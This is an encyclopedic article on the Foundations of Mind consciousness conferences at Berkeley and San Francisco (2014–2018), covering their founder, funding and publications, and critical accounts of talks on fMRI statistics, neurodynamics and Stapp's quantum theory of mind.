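# Foundations of Mind, the Berkeley consciousness conference and its recorded talks

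## Who runs Foundations of Mind, when it met and what was recorded

Foundations of Mind (FOM) is an independent conference and publishing project on the nature of the mind. The Irish cognitive scientist Seán Ó Nualláin founded and directs it. Between 2014 and 2018 the project held three conferences at the University of California, Berkeley, two in San Francisco and a smaller residential meeting in Siena, Italy. It also published seven volumes of papers, six of them as special issues of *Cosmos and History*, a free online philosophy journal. Speakers at the meetings included physicists, neuroscientists, linguists, biologists, parapsychologists and writers on religion.

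On its website, Foundations of Mind traces the project to the view that cognitive science (the study of the mind as a system that processes information) and neuroscience are "inherently inadequate" as a basis for a science of mind, since both rest on reductionism and classical physics. Ó Nualláin (2015), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, named three themes: a refusal to reduce mind to whatever theory academic psychology currently holds, an assertion of human freedom, and a new division of nature into levels that differ in kind. These themes don't depend on physics, but the series is distinctive in also claiming that quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things, makes room for free will.

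### Basic terms

The sense of consciousness that matters most at FOM is having experience at all, as distinct from what one experiences. A person who looks at a red cup and then hears a bell is conscious throughout, though the content of her experience changes. Ó Nualláin opened the 2014 conference with this distinction in his *Introduction by Conference Chair*. He traced it to Alexander, a commentator on Aristotle writing around 200 AD, and argued that separating awareness from its contents lets researchers examine the contents in more detail.

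The philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness in the 1990s. A neuroscientist might explain how a brain tells red from green, or how it produces the words "I see red". The hard problem is why this processing comes with experience, when it could apparently go on without it. In his conclusions from the 2014 conference, Ó Nualláin called the problem "simply nonsense", and in *Dualism, Platonism and Voluntarism*, Ó Nualláin (2016) argued that solving it would reduce the arts to the sciences. He has nonetheless given space to people who take it seriously, including the physicist Jack Sarfatti, who claims to have solved it.

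Reductionism means explaining something by its more basic parts, as physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. A stronger version, eliminative reduction, holds that only the lowest level explains anything, so talk of neurons would replace talk of beliefs and decisions. On its website, FOM objects to reductionism in general, but the programme for one 2014 panel described science as a reductionist enterprise and rejected only the eliminative kind.

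Superposition and collapse come from quantum mechanics. Before anyone measures an electron's spin, the theory can describe it by a superposition, a combination of states such as a|up⟩ + b|down⟩, where |a|² is the probability of finding "up", |b|² is the probability of finding "down", and the two add to 1. The two parts can interfere with each other as waves do, so a superposition is different from simply not knowing which way up a coin is under a cup. A measurement gives only one result, and the standard description then changes to just |up⟩ or just |down⟩, which is called collapse. Schrödinger's equation governs how quantum states develop the rest of the time, but it does not produce collapse, and physicists disagree about what causes it or whether it happens at all.

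Several FOM speakers say the observer's mind plays a part in collapse. The everyday meaning of "observation" makes this view sound more orthodox than it is. According to *Why physics should care about the mind*, physicists usually use the word to mean something closer to measurement, in which the mind plays no substantive role.

### The founder

Ó Nualláin has a master's degree in psychology from University College Dublin and a doctorate in computer science from Trinity College Dublin, according to Interalia Magazine's *About Seán Ó Nualláin*. His early work was on language and computers, and *Introduction to Foundations of Mind VII on Fields* (Ó Nualláin, 2018) describes Bloom, a program with a speech interface that guided tourists around Dublin in ordinary language and was in prototype by 1986. By his own account in *Foundations of Mind V Introduction* (2018), he had tenure at 29 and set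 up a degree programme at Dublin City University. His post there ended in a dismissal that he disputes.

From 2002 to 2012 Ó Nualláin was a visiting scholar at Stanford and Berkeley, in departments that ranged from computer science and philosophy to molecular biology. According to Interalia Magazine, the academic senates of both universities eventually approved him as a faculty member. Three older scholars influenced his work there. Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher, tried to base theories of mind and world on axioms. Richard Strohman, a Berkeley biologist, argued that genes alone explain little about health and disease. Walter Freeman, also at Berkeley, studied the brain as shifting patterns of activity across large groups of neurons, an approach called neurodynamics. Ó Nualláin describes himself as the last full-time researcher in Freeman's laboratory, in 2007–2008.

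The FOM programmes follow these interests closely. Neurodynamics and the foundations of biology recur often, and the 2015 conference had a whole session on Suppes's last work. The founder left Stanford in 2012 over a visa restriction and worked full-time as a Celtic and jazz musician, and he is open to the idea that FOM's very wide themes are "a manifestation of professional frustration, if a happy one". Coast to Coast AM, an American late-night radio programme on which he has talked about the project, also introduces him as a working musician.

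He also runs an online college called University of Ireland. It has no connection with the Irish state universities and began as a parody of commercial higher education. It does not seek accreditation, though he says he has taught its material for credit at established universities.

### From Sheffield to Siena

The Berkeley conferences continued an older Irish series. Ó Nualláin counted the 2014 event as the fifth annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society of Ireland, and noted that the first was also held abroad, in Sheffield. Larson, in *The Search for Consciousness*, dates the Sheffield meeting to 1995 and places later ones in Dublin. By that date, the five meetings spanned nineteen years, so they were not held every year. One of the earlier meetings, on language, vision and music, led to a book in 2002. Ó Nualláin kept using the older count for a while alongside the new one. In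 *proceedings fom 2/ first cfp FOM 3* (2015), his call for papers for the following year, he described the third Berkeley conference as "our 7th".

Melanie O'Reilly, a singer who performs with Ó Nualláin, had the idea of going to Berkeley. He credits her in the 2016 book, where he also says that they ran the conference the way they run their gigs. He started work less than five months beforehand, on a €50 laptop from a yard sale in Normandy, and sent a call for papers to a linguistics mailing list only six weeks before the conference opened (Ó Nualláin, 2014, *Foundations of Mind*). The call already named the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the physicist Henry Stapp among the speakers. O'Reilly sang at the reception.

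The conference led directly to free fortnightly seminars in a Berkeley psychology building, which Foundations of Mind (2014) announced that April, and to an email list whose arguments were later published as part of a book. Cynthia Sue Larson, who writes on quantum physics and everyday life, gave a paper in 2014, chaired a session in 2015 and became the series' chronicler. Ó Nualláin's introductions largely reprint his announcements and refer readers to Larson's blog for an account of the day. Larson called the project "truly extraordinary" in her 2014 interview with him, so the record of these events comes mostly from people who wanted them to succeed.

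Allan Combs brought the series to San Francisco. He directed the Center for Consciousness Studies at the California Institute of Integral Studies (CIIS), a private graduate school whose profile *Allan Leslie Combs* describes him as a neuropsychologist and systems theorist. FOM organised the January 2017 conference, and his centre hosted it (Ó Nualláin, 2017, in *Foundations of Mind 4*).

| Date | Place | Title | Publication |
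|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 March 2014 | International House, UC Berkeley | Cognition and Consciousness | FOM I: *Cosmos and History* 10(1), 2014; further papers in FOM VI |
| 13–15 August 2015 | UC Berkeley | A Dialogue Among World Views | FOM II: *Cosmos and History* 11(2), 2015 |
| 18–20 May 2016 | International House, UC Berkeley | Reparsing Nature: Science as if Being Mattered | FOM III: *Cosmos and History* 12(2), 2016 |
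| 27 January 2017 | CIIS, San Francisco | Quantum Mechanics Meets Neurodynamics | FOM IV: *Cosmos and History* 13(2), 2017 |
| 3–4 November 2017 | CIIS, San Francisco | The New AI Scare | FOM V: *Cosmos and History* 14(1), 2018 |
| April 2018 (planned for 16–22) | Siena | The Form Within: FOM Meets Gestalt | No proceedings of its own; it suggested the theme of FOM VII |
| 2–7 September 2018 (as announced) | Noceto retreat centre, Siena | Summer school on natural and artificial intelligence | None |

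The first San Francisco conference very probably took place on 27 January 2017, the date given in both the organiser's announcement and his introduction to the next volume. The journal's record of Ó Nualláin (2017), in *Foundations of Mind IV*, gives 31 January.

Foundations of Mind I to V were conferences, but VI and VII are publications. FOM VI is the 2016 book *Dualism, Platonism and Voluntarism*, from Cambridge Scholars Publishing, which collects papers held over from the 2014 conference and exchanges from the email list. It came out before IV and V, and its introduction describes it as the second volume of proceedings. Ó Nualláin numbered it VI in a footnote to the 2018 issue on fields, which is itself VII. The Siena meetings have no number.

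### Siena and the volume on fields

The April 2018 meeting brought FOM together with European Gestalt psychologists and therapists. Gestalt psychology holds that people perceive organised wholes rather than assembling them from separate sensations. Ten invited residents were to talk for three days, then spend four more working out common positions that could go into grant proposals. According to Ó Nualláin, the meeting produced the idea that the concept of the field joins the mathematical side of FOM to the therapists' exploration of subjective experience. He made the field the theme of the next volume.

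A field in physics assigns a quantity to every point in space. Temperature in a room is a scalar field, with one number at each point, and wind is a vector field, because each point also has a direction. Einstein's theory of gravity uses tensors, which attach a larger array of numbers to each point. The call for papers asked which sort of field the brain is. It said that recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) and blood flow (fMRI) give scalars, but that the brain might also have to physically implement fourth-order tensors, because some educated brains understand them. That last step is doubtful, because a computer made of two-state switches can calculate with tensors even though no switch in it resembles one.

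The call also mentioned that the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had identified the fields of perception with the electrical fields that EEG records. Experiments did not support this, and Freeman dated the end of field theory in brain science to that mistake. The call still invited authors to extend fields to relations between people, as the psychologist Kurt Lewin had done. It suggested that quantum entanglement, a correlation between separated particles that no classical account of independent parts reproduces, might be part of what passes between therapist and patient, but added that this "may or may not be a bridge too far".

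The papers were as varied as the invitation. Beverly Rubik and Harry Jabs tried to rehabilitate the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Larson discussed the physicist John Wheeler's parable about a game of twenty questions in which nobody has chosen the word in advance and each answer need only fit the earlier ones. Wheeler thought measurement was similar, in that the question helps to settle the fact. Ó Nualláin himself concluded that quantum field theory, which treats particles as excitations of fields, should serve as the common language for all of it.

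It is hard to see how the word "field" can cover all these meanings. Maxwell's equations predict the strength of an electromagnetic field at a given place and time, while Lewin's social field allows no comparable prediction. The "biofield" is said to be an energy field that surrounds and regulates living bodies. Ó Nualláin calls it an established scientific fact, but mainstream physicists and biologists do not recognise it.

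### What was filmed

The first Berkeley conference was filmed. In his 2014 introduction, Ó Nualláin mentions a videotaped session on quantum mechanics and the mind, which he intended to release unedited, and asks readers to write to him if they want to see it. There was apparently much more footage, since Larson reports that the $75 online course he opened that September included video of the entire conference. The other recording that can be dated is a talk on remote viewing that the physicist Russell Targ gave on 27 January 2017 and FOM released that August. Ó Nualláin also planned to film the three days of discussion in Siena, but he doesn't mention a film in his introduction to the volume that followed.

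The project's website has a "Videos" page. Searches have found no YouTube channel page under the project's name and no FOM event after 2018, though this doesn't show that the channel or the project has ended.

For most of the talks, the printed papers are the record, though an imperfect one. Some speakers in 2014 never submitted a paper, and some authors never attended, including a Trappist monk whose abbot restricted his trips outside the monastery.

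### Money, copyright and readers

FOM charges no fees to read or publish its papers, and authors keep their copyright. An editor's note in the fifth volume compares this with a typical fee of about $2,000 at open-access journals and suggests a donation of $5 per download. Ó Nualláin thanks Arran Gare, the philosopher who edits *Cosmos and History*, for making the arrangement possible. Ó Nualláin organises the conference and helps select its papers. He also introduces the special issues, explaining what the papers show together, and usually contributes papers to them. According to the calls for papers, submissions will be peer reviewed, and the call in Ó Nualláin's *FOM/CIIS special event Jan 2017* (2016) adds that all reviews will be public.

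The fourth volume, *Foundations of Mind IV* (*Cosmos and History*, 2017), lists 22 articles on subjects as varied as quantum field theory, psychical research and Leonardo da Vinci's world map. A year later Ó Nualláin complained that consciousness studies had lost its subject because anything the mind apprehends now counts as part of it, a complaint that could also be made about his own volumes.

According to the same editor's note, FOM "has never taken either corporate or state money" and is funded entirely by donations. In 2015, however, Ó Nualláin wrote that the first two conferences had run without corporate or state funds, but that an unsolicited corporate donation had paid for a party with free food, drink and an uilleann piper. He did not name the company or the sum. The two accounts agree if "taken" means "taken to run the conferences", but as worded the later claim is wrong. It also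 leaves out entrance fees, which in 2015 were $200 for early payment and $300 after that, with free entry for Berkeley students. None of this suggests hidden backing. Ó Nualláin paid for the 2014 conference himself, the January 2017 one asked for a voluntary $100, and in the summer of 2018 he called the donations "derisory". That December, in *Reparsing Nature*, Ó Nualláin (2018) wrote that the project "continues to struggle financially".

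Output still grew quickly. By Ó Nualláin's count, FOM had published 79 papers by November 2016 and more than 150, from over 100 authors, by early 2018. He puts downloads at 150,000 a year in spring 2017 and about 220,000 a year in 2018. He believes this makes FOM the most downloaded series of conference proceedings in the modern science of mind, but gives no figures for rival series. In a call for papers on the same page as Foundations of Mind's *FOM 5 schedule* (2017), he also claims more than 27 million page views a year. That is hard to believe as stated, since it works out at 180 views for every download. The figure may count traffic to the whole journal, or automated visits.

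The smaller numbers are easier to believe: 4,333 downloads for the fourth volume in its first month, with more than 750 for its most popular papers. Some people were probably drawn by particular names. Ó Nualláin reports record downloads for Fritjof Capra, a physicist and popular author, and for Christopher Langan, an independent writer without a degree who is famous for his IQ scores.

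## The first Berkeley conference, March 2014

Ó Nualláin devoted the first day of the conference to cognition and the second to consciousness, neuroscience and quantum mechanics. His preliminary schedule gave each panellist 15 minutes to speak, followed by half an hour of debate among the panellists before the audience joined in.

Jacob Needleman, a philosopher at San Francisco State University, spoke first. He suggested that some state of consciousness is to waking what waking is to sleep, and that most people have experienced it in moments of crisis, grief or great joy. In the text that Ó Nualláin printed in 2016, Needleman calls the disciplined study of such states "inner empiricism" and considers it as rigorous as anything in modern science. He also says that a normal person can't expect to repeat its results in a laboratory, because they depend on humility and a sense of the sacred.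 That makes the comparison with science hard to accept, since an experimental result is most convincing when people who doubt it can reproduce it.

Robert Spitzer, a Catholic priest from the Magis Institute, followed with the fine-tuning argument, which starts from the claim that a tiny change in the early universe's rate of expansion, or in certain physical constants, would have made life impossible. In his account of the conference, Ó Nualláin dismisses the usual reply that ours is one of very many universes, saying that searches have found no others, but mentions that sceptics such as Victor Stenger dispute the fine-tuning itself.

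After lunch Jerome Feldman, of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, defended non-eliminative reductionism. He thought cognitive science was too closely tied to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and wanted to start instead from "actionability", an organism's active assessment of its own actions. The linguist Leonard Talmy then compared language with vision and music.

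Stuart Kauffman opened the second day with "recoherence", the idea that a system can regain quantum behaviour it has lost to its surroundings, and the Berkeley anthropologist Terrence Deacon replied. That afternoon Henry Stapp presented his theory of mind to a panel of critics. Cosmos and History's *Foundations of Mind I* (2014) has 18 articles but none by Spitzer, Feldman or Deacon, so Ó Nualláin's account is the main printed source for their talks. The manifesto that ends his account is based mostly on subjects that Ed Vul, Walter Freeman and Stapp had discussed.

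### Vul and the "voodoo correlations"

Vul, a psychologist at UC San Diego, chaired a panel with "voodoo correlations" in its title. The phrase came from the original title of a paper on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) that had started a dispute in the field five years earlier. An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons, in small cubes of brain called voxels. A single image has 40,000 to 500,000 voxels.

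Suppose researchers want to know which part of the brain is related to anxiety. They scan some volunteers, give each an anxiety score and calculate how closely each voxel's activity follows the score across the group. They keep the voxels where the correlation is above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and report the average correlation in those voxels. That average has to be above 0.8, whether or not those voxels are related to anxiety, because the researchers have discarded everything lower. With 13 volunteers and 40,000 voxels of pure noise, about 20 voxels will correlate above 0.8 by chance with any score, even a random one. Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation in another.

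Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began from correlations that looked too good for the instruments. A measure's reliability is how closely it agrees with itself on a second occasion, and two unreliable measures cannot correlate perfectly even if the things they measure do:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

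They put the reliability of personality scales at about 0.8 and of fMRI at about 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship should then produce a measured correlation of about 0.74. Yet one experiment on 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at being left out of a game and activity in one brain region, and another had reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

To find out how such numbers arose, Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and emailed the authors about their methods. They received answers about 53 of the articles. In 28 of these (53%), the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait across people, and then reported the correlation from the same data. Vul and colleagues attributed the vast majority of the implausibly high figures to this method.

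Some of the criticized researchers replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single step that identifies regions reliably related to a trait, and that the survey had only asked how people plotted their data afterwards. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and said it mostly repeated points the field already knew, such as the need to correct for testing thousands of voxels at once. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds, since only a huge correlation can pass a strict threshold in a small sample.

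A strict test can show that a brain region and a trait are related, and many of the criticised findings may be sound in that sense. Despite these replies, the size of the correlation in the voxels that passed is still biased upwards, and Yarkoni's argument helps to explain why. Vul's group later distinguished this common error from a rarer and almost fatal one, a faulty correction for the number of voxels tested. Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back* calls this the "Forman error", and only two papers were known to contain it at that point.

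At Berkeley, Vul warned his audience not to read his analysis as a wholesale rejection of fMRI. His conference paper, *Reductionism and Practicality* (Smith and Vul, 2014), is consistent with that warning. Smith and Vul use the example of a smartphone correcting a typing error. The phone's dictionary explains which word it will suggest, its search algorithm explains how quickly, and its battery chemistry explains why the process takes more power in cold weather. Nobody could work out what is in the dictionary by studying the battery. Similarly, a surgeon can't use a theory of how people search their memories to decide which tissue to spare, because that requires knowing where things happen in the brain. Ó Nualláin reports Vul's warning, but his own account compares the search for mental faculties in brain scans to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from bumps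 on the skull. Vul's statistics don't support such a broad dismissal.

### Freeman's brain-wide field

Walter Freeman joined Feldman's panel, though he was not on the preliminary schedule. He studied the pattern that a wave of electrical activity makes across a wide area of the brain, whereas most fMRI researchers ask which spots are active.

In *Consciousness Began with a Hunter's Plan*, Freeman (2014) started from smell, which he took to be the oldest sense. He had recorded from the olfactory bulb of animals with an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes. With each sniff, the whole bulb produced a burst of three to five cycles of fast oscillation, stronger at some electrodes than at others. The pattern of strong and weak places identified the odour only if the animal had learned to respond to it, and the pattern changed with the animal's experience. Freeman concluded that the pattern expresses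 what the animal remembers about the odour and isn't a copy of the odour itself. Recordings from the brain areas for touch, hearing and sight gave similar results.

The evidence for a pattern across the whole brain came from six human volunteers with 64 electrodes on their scalps. They attended to a random sequence of stimuli they could see or feel, and pressed a button whenever a particular combination occurred. Between the stimulus and the button press, Freeman and his co-workers found bursts whose patterns formed tight clusters in at least three successive periods. They could use these patterns to tell which stimulus the person had received. They then removed electrodes at random and found that no electrode mattered more than any other. Freeman inferred that the information was spread over the whole area of the shared wave.

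He used these measurements to form a hypothesis about how the brain gets from one action to the next. A familiar stimulus first makes one sensory area shift abruptly from disordered to synchronised activity. A second shift, in the entorhinal cortex, combines the senses. The third spreads over most or all of the cortex, lasts about a tenth of a second, and prepares both the animal's next movement and its expectation of what it will sense as it moves. Freeman then added what he called a conjecture, that "we experience this wave packet as consciousness".

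The recordings don't show that the pattern is tied to experience. As Freeman describes it, the human experiment matched brain patterns with stimuli but did not compare stimuli that people noticed with ones that they missed. The skull also blurs electrical signals, so neighbouring electrodes partly record the same source, which could help explain why no single electrode mattered much. Ó Nualláin, who had worked in Freeman's laboratory, raised a similar concern in a September 2014 post on the same blog page as *Cognitive science and the real world; ism's and isn'ts* (2014). He said that a grid of 64 electrodes gives at most two separate signals and that EEG is too coarse to show synchrony. He still thought Freeman was right that brief, highly ordered states recur several times a second.

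### Stapp's theory of the conscious choice

Stapp, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gave consciousness a much larger role. He started from the account of measurement that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1932. José Acacio de Barros of San Francisco State University chaired the session and had also agreed to criticise Stapp in it. *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind* (de Barros, 2014) goes through von Neumann's reasoning step by step.

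Take an electron in the superposition a|up⟩ + b|down⟩ and an instrument whose pointer is at "ready". A working instrument turns |up⟩|ready⟩ into |up⟩|pointer up⟩, and does the same for "down". Schrödinger's equation is linear, which means that it acts on each part of a sum separately. The electron and the instrument therefore end up together in

a|up⟩|pointer up⟩ + b|down⟩|pointer down⟩

and there is still no single result. The same reasoning applies to the light that leaves the pointer, the eye, the optic nerve and the brain. But nobody ever sees a pointer in two positions at once. On de Barros's reading, von Neumann concluded that the collapse happens where this chain meets the mind. Historians are less sure that he believed this, since he also showed that one can draw the line at any point in the chain without changing the predictions. *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse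 Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?* (2016) classes the view that consciousness causes collapse as substance dualism, on which mind and matter are different kinds of thing.

In *Mind, Brain, and Neuroscience*, Stapp (2014) argued that an observer has to put a yes-or-no question to nature before anything definite can happen. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each answer but does not determine which question the observer asks. Stapp took that choice to be free and to come from the mind.

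A choice of question would make little difference to the brain if the answers were left to chance. Stapp's solution was the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement holds a system in place. Imagine a system with two states, A and B, which starts in A and would turn completely into B after a time T. The probability of still finding it in A at time t is cos²(πt/2T). Now measure it n times at equal intervals. Each time the answer is "A", the system collapses back to pure A and has to start again, so the probability of getting through one interval is cos²(π/2n). The probability of finding A every time is

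[cos²(π/2n)]ⁿ

This is 0 with one measurement at the end, about 0.78 with 10 measurements, and about 0.98 with 100. The effect works because the risk of a flip at first grows with the square of the time. Halving the interval between measurements cuts the risk in each interval to about a quarter but only doubles the number of intervals.

Stapp used a version in which the question changes slightly each time and the system's state follows. He modeled a small column of the motor cortex as an oscillator, like a pendulum, swinging 20 times a second. From the column's size and the strength of its magnetic field, about half a trillionth of a tesla, he calculated an amplitude R of about 9 in quantum units. If the mind asks whether the amplitude is R + Δ, the probability of a "yes" is about 1 − Δ² when Δ is small. Asking in a single step whether the amplitude has gone from 9 to 10 would get a "yes"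 only about 37% of the time. If the mind instead asked ten questions in steps of 0.1, each would get a "yes" about 99% of the time, and all ten would do so about 90% of the time.

Stapp then turned to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys, which showed structure over intervals of 10 milliseconds. Ten probing questions in that time means one per millisecond, an ordinary speed for the brain, so the theory doesn't need impossibly fast probing. This isn't evidence that any probing takes place, because Stapp calculated the rate by assuming that the Zeno effect governed the monkeys' movements.

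### Decoherence and the apparatus in the brain

The best-known objection to theories like Stapp's is decoherence, the loss of observable quantum interference when a system interacts with its surroundings. In a warm, wet brain, ions and water molecules collide constantly. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would decohere within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain's processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

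Before the conference, Stapp (2000) had argued in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* that rapid decoherence doesn't stop mental effort from working. His list of his own writings, *Some of My Recent Papers and Communications in Various Versions*, includes replies to Tegmark from 2000 and 2003. Decoherence stops the alternatives from interfering with each other but doesn't choose among them, so his theory still has a role for the observer. He also built his model from coherent states, the quantum states that behave most like ordinary pendulums, which survive contact with their surroundings better than most. Bourget (2004), in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind*, also rejected the decoherence objection, but he thought the theory failed for other reasons, including that a will that worked through the Zeno effect would always be weak.

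Danko Georgiev tried to make the objection more exact. He had proved a theorem against the model, which Stapp accepted as mathematics but thought harmless. Stapp replied that a two-state system was too simple to stand for a brain, that the proof left out collapse, and that the mind can have a Zeno effect without slowing decoherence. Georgiev therefore included collapse in *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain* (2014), which simulated a mind probing a model brain with and without decoherence. With collapse, the Zeno effect broke down in sudden random jumps instead of the gradual spread of probabilities in the earlier treatment. The averages were the same, so Stapp's reply about collapse fails, but his other two replies don't depend on it.

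De Barros argued that decoherence makes von Neumann's theory less necessary without refuting it, because it explains why large objects look classical without giving the mind any special physics. Decoherence also probably makes the theory impossible to test, since nobody could observe a superposition that had lasted until it reached the brain. He also doubted Stapp's choice of the magnetic field. The electric field in the same tissue carries billions of times more energy, and classical physics describes it well. Even a tenfold increase in the magnetic field might have no appreciable effect on a neuron.

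His main criticism was that the theory is circular. To measure an electron's spin, somebody has to put a magnet in its path, and a mind cannot do that just by deciding to. Asking whether an oscillation has amplitude R + Δ, and then whether it has R + 2Δ, likewise requires two different physical arrangements in the brain. If the mind can switch between them, it is already moving matter, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Donald had made a similar point in *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp*, asking what biological apparatus in the brain serves this purpose.

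Kathryn Laskey of George Mason University, another of the speakers, suggested a repair, which de Barros published with his criticism. In her version, the brain runs through a repeating cycle of questions by itself, and the mind only chooses when to look. The oscillation grows if the mind watches during the right quarter of the cycle, and nothing changes if it looks away. The mind no longer has to build anything, and researchers could in principle search for such a cycle. The repair still assumes that a non-physical mind can decide when to look, but that is a smaller assumption than Stapp's.

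De Barros also questioned the motive for the theory. Stapp had told him that he wanted decisions to be neither fixed in advance nor random. De Barros replied that people's choices do break the rules of classical probability, because they depend on context, but that networks of neurons obeying classical physics can produce the same patterns.

The 2016 book of conference papers has a two-page response from de Barros and a six-page answer from Stapp. Its editor, Ó Nualláin, decided that Stapp had come through "with flying colors". That is fair on decoherence, where de Barros had largely agreed with Stapp, but too generous on the circularity. The theory needs something like Laskey's cycle to escape the circularity, and Stapp's 2014 paper doesn't include anything like it.

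### The manifesto

Ó Nualláin ended his account with a "Quantum Neuroscience Manifesto" and eight conclusions, which he presented as the participants' shared realisation. In the manifesto he asks whether neuroscientists were ever right to look for decisions and intentions in the brain. As he reads von Neumann's scheme, these belong to the observer, while the brain is part of the quantum world that the observer questions. He wonders whether free will might then exist "in an absolute scientific sense". He also suggests that much of the brain's work happens at electrical synapses, direct connections between neurons which he says transmit in femtoseconds. Measured delays are closer to a tenth of a millisecond, about a hundred billion times longer.

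The talks best support his second conclusion, that neuroscientists should study oscillations and changing patterns over time. Freeman's recordings are a good reason to do so, but they don't support the claim, also in that conclusion, that the brain's formalism must include tensors. Freeman also backed the call for more physicists because he thought brain tissue would need its own physical models. Talmy's comparison of language with vision and music fits the demand to take linguistics seriously. The Berkeley vision scientist Stanley Klein complained that students get trapped in senior researchers' projects, which is relevant to the conclusion that science needs a different funding system.

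Another conclusion is that von Neumann's arguments "still hold up". They do in the limited sense that nobody at the conference showed them to be inconsistent, but de Barros argued that there is no longer much reason to adopt them. The claim that neuroscience has done at least as badly as philosophy in explaining the mind goes well beyond Vul, who thought that researchers know very little at any level and need all of the levels. Ó Nualláin's case for attending to spiritual accounts in the meantime rests largely on Needleman, who described inner evidence without giving a way to check it. A further conclusion is that the hard problem is nonsense, but Freeman listed the problem among the three "Grand Challenges" facing the field and left it to philosophers.

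Freeman is an awkward ally for Stapp on free will too. He and Ó Nualláin led a *Neurodynamics and consciousness workshop* (2014) that May, and its announcement included an introduction to Freeman's work. According to the introduction, people have no conscious will, only a conscious "won't", and they experience an intention as a cause when it comes to their attention. Stapp's theory requires the conscious choice to come first.

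## From physics to parapsychology, 2015 to January 2017

The second Berkeley conference, in August 2015, added ecology, meditation and Indian philosophy to the previous year's physics and neuroscience. In the later of two schedules, Foundations of Mind gave a day each to metaphysics, science and ecological consciousness. Session topics included living by quantum principles and universities that fly in star academics for a month or two.

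The announced speakers and the published ones only partly overlap. The first call for papers (Foundations of Mind, 2015) listed Terrence Deacon and the physicist Menas Kafatos as confirmed, but neither is in the later schedule. Cosmos and History's *Foundations of Mind II* (2015) has 24 papers besides the introduction, including one by Kafatos but none by Stapp, Kauffman, Needleman or Freeman. Ó Nualláin, writing after the event, includes Stapp, Kauffman and Needleman in the "dialogue" and says that not everyone is in the volume. He also recalls Freeman arriving early at the reception to chat with the piper.

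### A dialogue of world views

Ó Nualláin put Stapp's "thoroughgoing dualism", in which a non-physical mind chooses what to ask of nature, at one extreme. He put the colleagues of Patrick Suppes, who had died in late 2014, at the other. They wanted to keep physics objective, even if that meant using negative probabilities.

An exaggerated example shows how a probability can be negative. Suppose there are three yes-or-no questions about a system, an experimenter can ask only two at a time, and the two answers always differ. The system can't have had all three answers ready in advance, because at least two of them would have to match. Probabilities of ½ for each of the three cases in which one answer differs from the other two, and −½ for the case in which all three agree, add up to 1. The first two answers differ when either of them is the odd one out, so the probability that they differ is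 ½ + ½ = 1, as observed, and the same is true of the other pairs. The negative probability is never observed directly, because nobody can ask all three questions at once. Real quantum experiments show weaker patterns of this kind. The method gives one consistent set of numbers without referring to a mind, but it doesn't explain what a negative probability means.

Howard Pattee, a theoretical biologist, also disagreed with Stapp in his paper *The Physics of Symbols Evolved Before Consciousness*. Pattee's "epistemic cut" separates a symbol or record from the thing it describes, and Ó Nualláin applies it to quantum measurement and to DNA's control over a cell. Cells were using DNA billions of years before brains existed. If that counts as measurement, measurement doesn't need a conscious observer.

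Fritjof Capra's systems view starts from the cell, a network of chemical reactions that keeps remaking its own parts. Following the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, Capra calls this self-maintaining activity cognition, so a bacterium that swims towards sugar has a simple form of it. This connects mind with biology partly by definition, and it leaves open whether the bacterium feels anything.

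Swami Prasannatmananda of the Vedanta Society was scheduled to represent a school of Indian philosophy. In the session's outline of Vedanta, "body" is a name for sensations and "mind" a name for thoughts, and both appear to an eternal, fundamental consciousness. Ó Nualláin (2016), in *Consciousness and Brain Science*, accepts that people have this experience but rejects the conclusion. He argues that science and the advanced arts depend on skills that people have practised until they can use them without thinking, so a philosophy in which everything arises in consciousness misses much of what minds do. He also blames Vedanta for classical India's supposed failure to advance, but offers little evidence for this sweeping claim.

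### A different cause at each level

The theme of the May 2016 conference was "Science as if Being Mattered". In the announcement, reprinted in his *Introduction* (2016), Ó Nualláin asked whether each level of nature needs its own type of causal explanation. His scheme borrows from Aristotle, who distinguished what sets a thing in motion (its efficient cause) from what it is made of, how it is arranged and what it is for.

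At the quantum level there may be no cause. An atom of carbon-14 has an even chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, and standard quantum mechanics doesn't explain why one atom decays today and its neighbour in 10,000 years. Ó Nualláin reasonably calls the question moot, since some interpretations of the theory include a hidden cause. At the level of billiard balls, efficient causes are enough. In biology he adds purpose, as when someone explains a heart by saying that it pumps blood. For people he adds beliefs and wishes, and eventually morality, because he thinks nobody can explain human behaviour without it.

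Much of this is uncontroversial as a description of scientific explanation. But natural selection explains how hearts came to have a function without any future goal acting on the past, and people's moral beliefs can affect their behaviour whether or not the beliefs are true. Smith and Vul's 2014 smartphone example also had several levels of explanation, all compatible with ordinary physics. For human freedom, Ó Nualláin needs the stronger claim that a decision can change what happens at the lower levels in a way that physics alone would not.

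He also said that ignoring these levels makes research projects fail. One of his examples in 2015 was machine translation, where he said "incessant crawling of the web" had produced mediocre results at best. Programs that learned from web text have since become very good at translating between major languages, so the example now counts against his claim.

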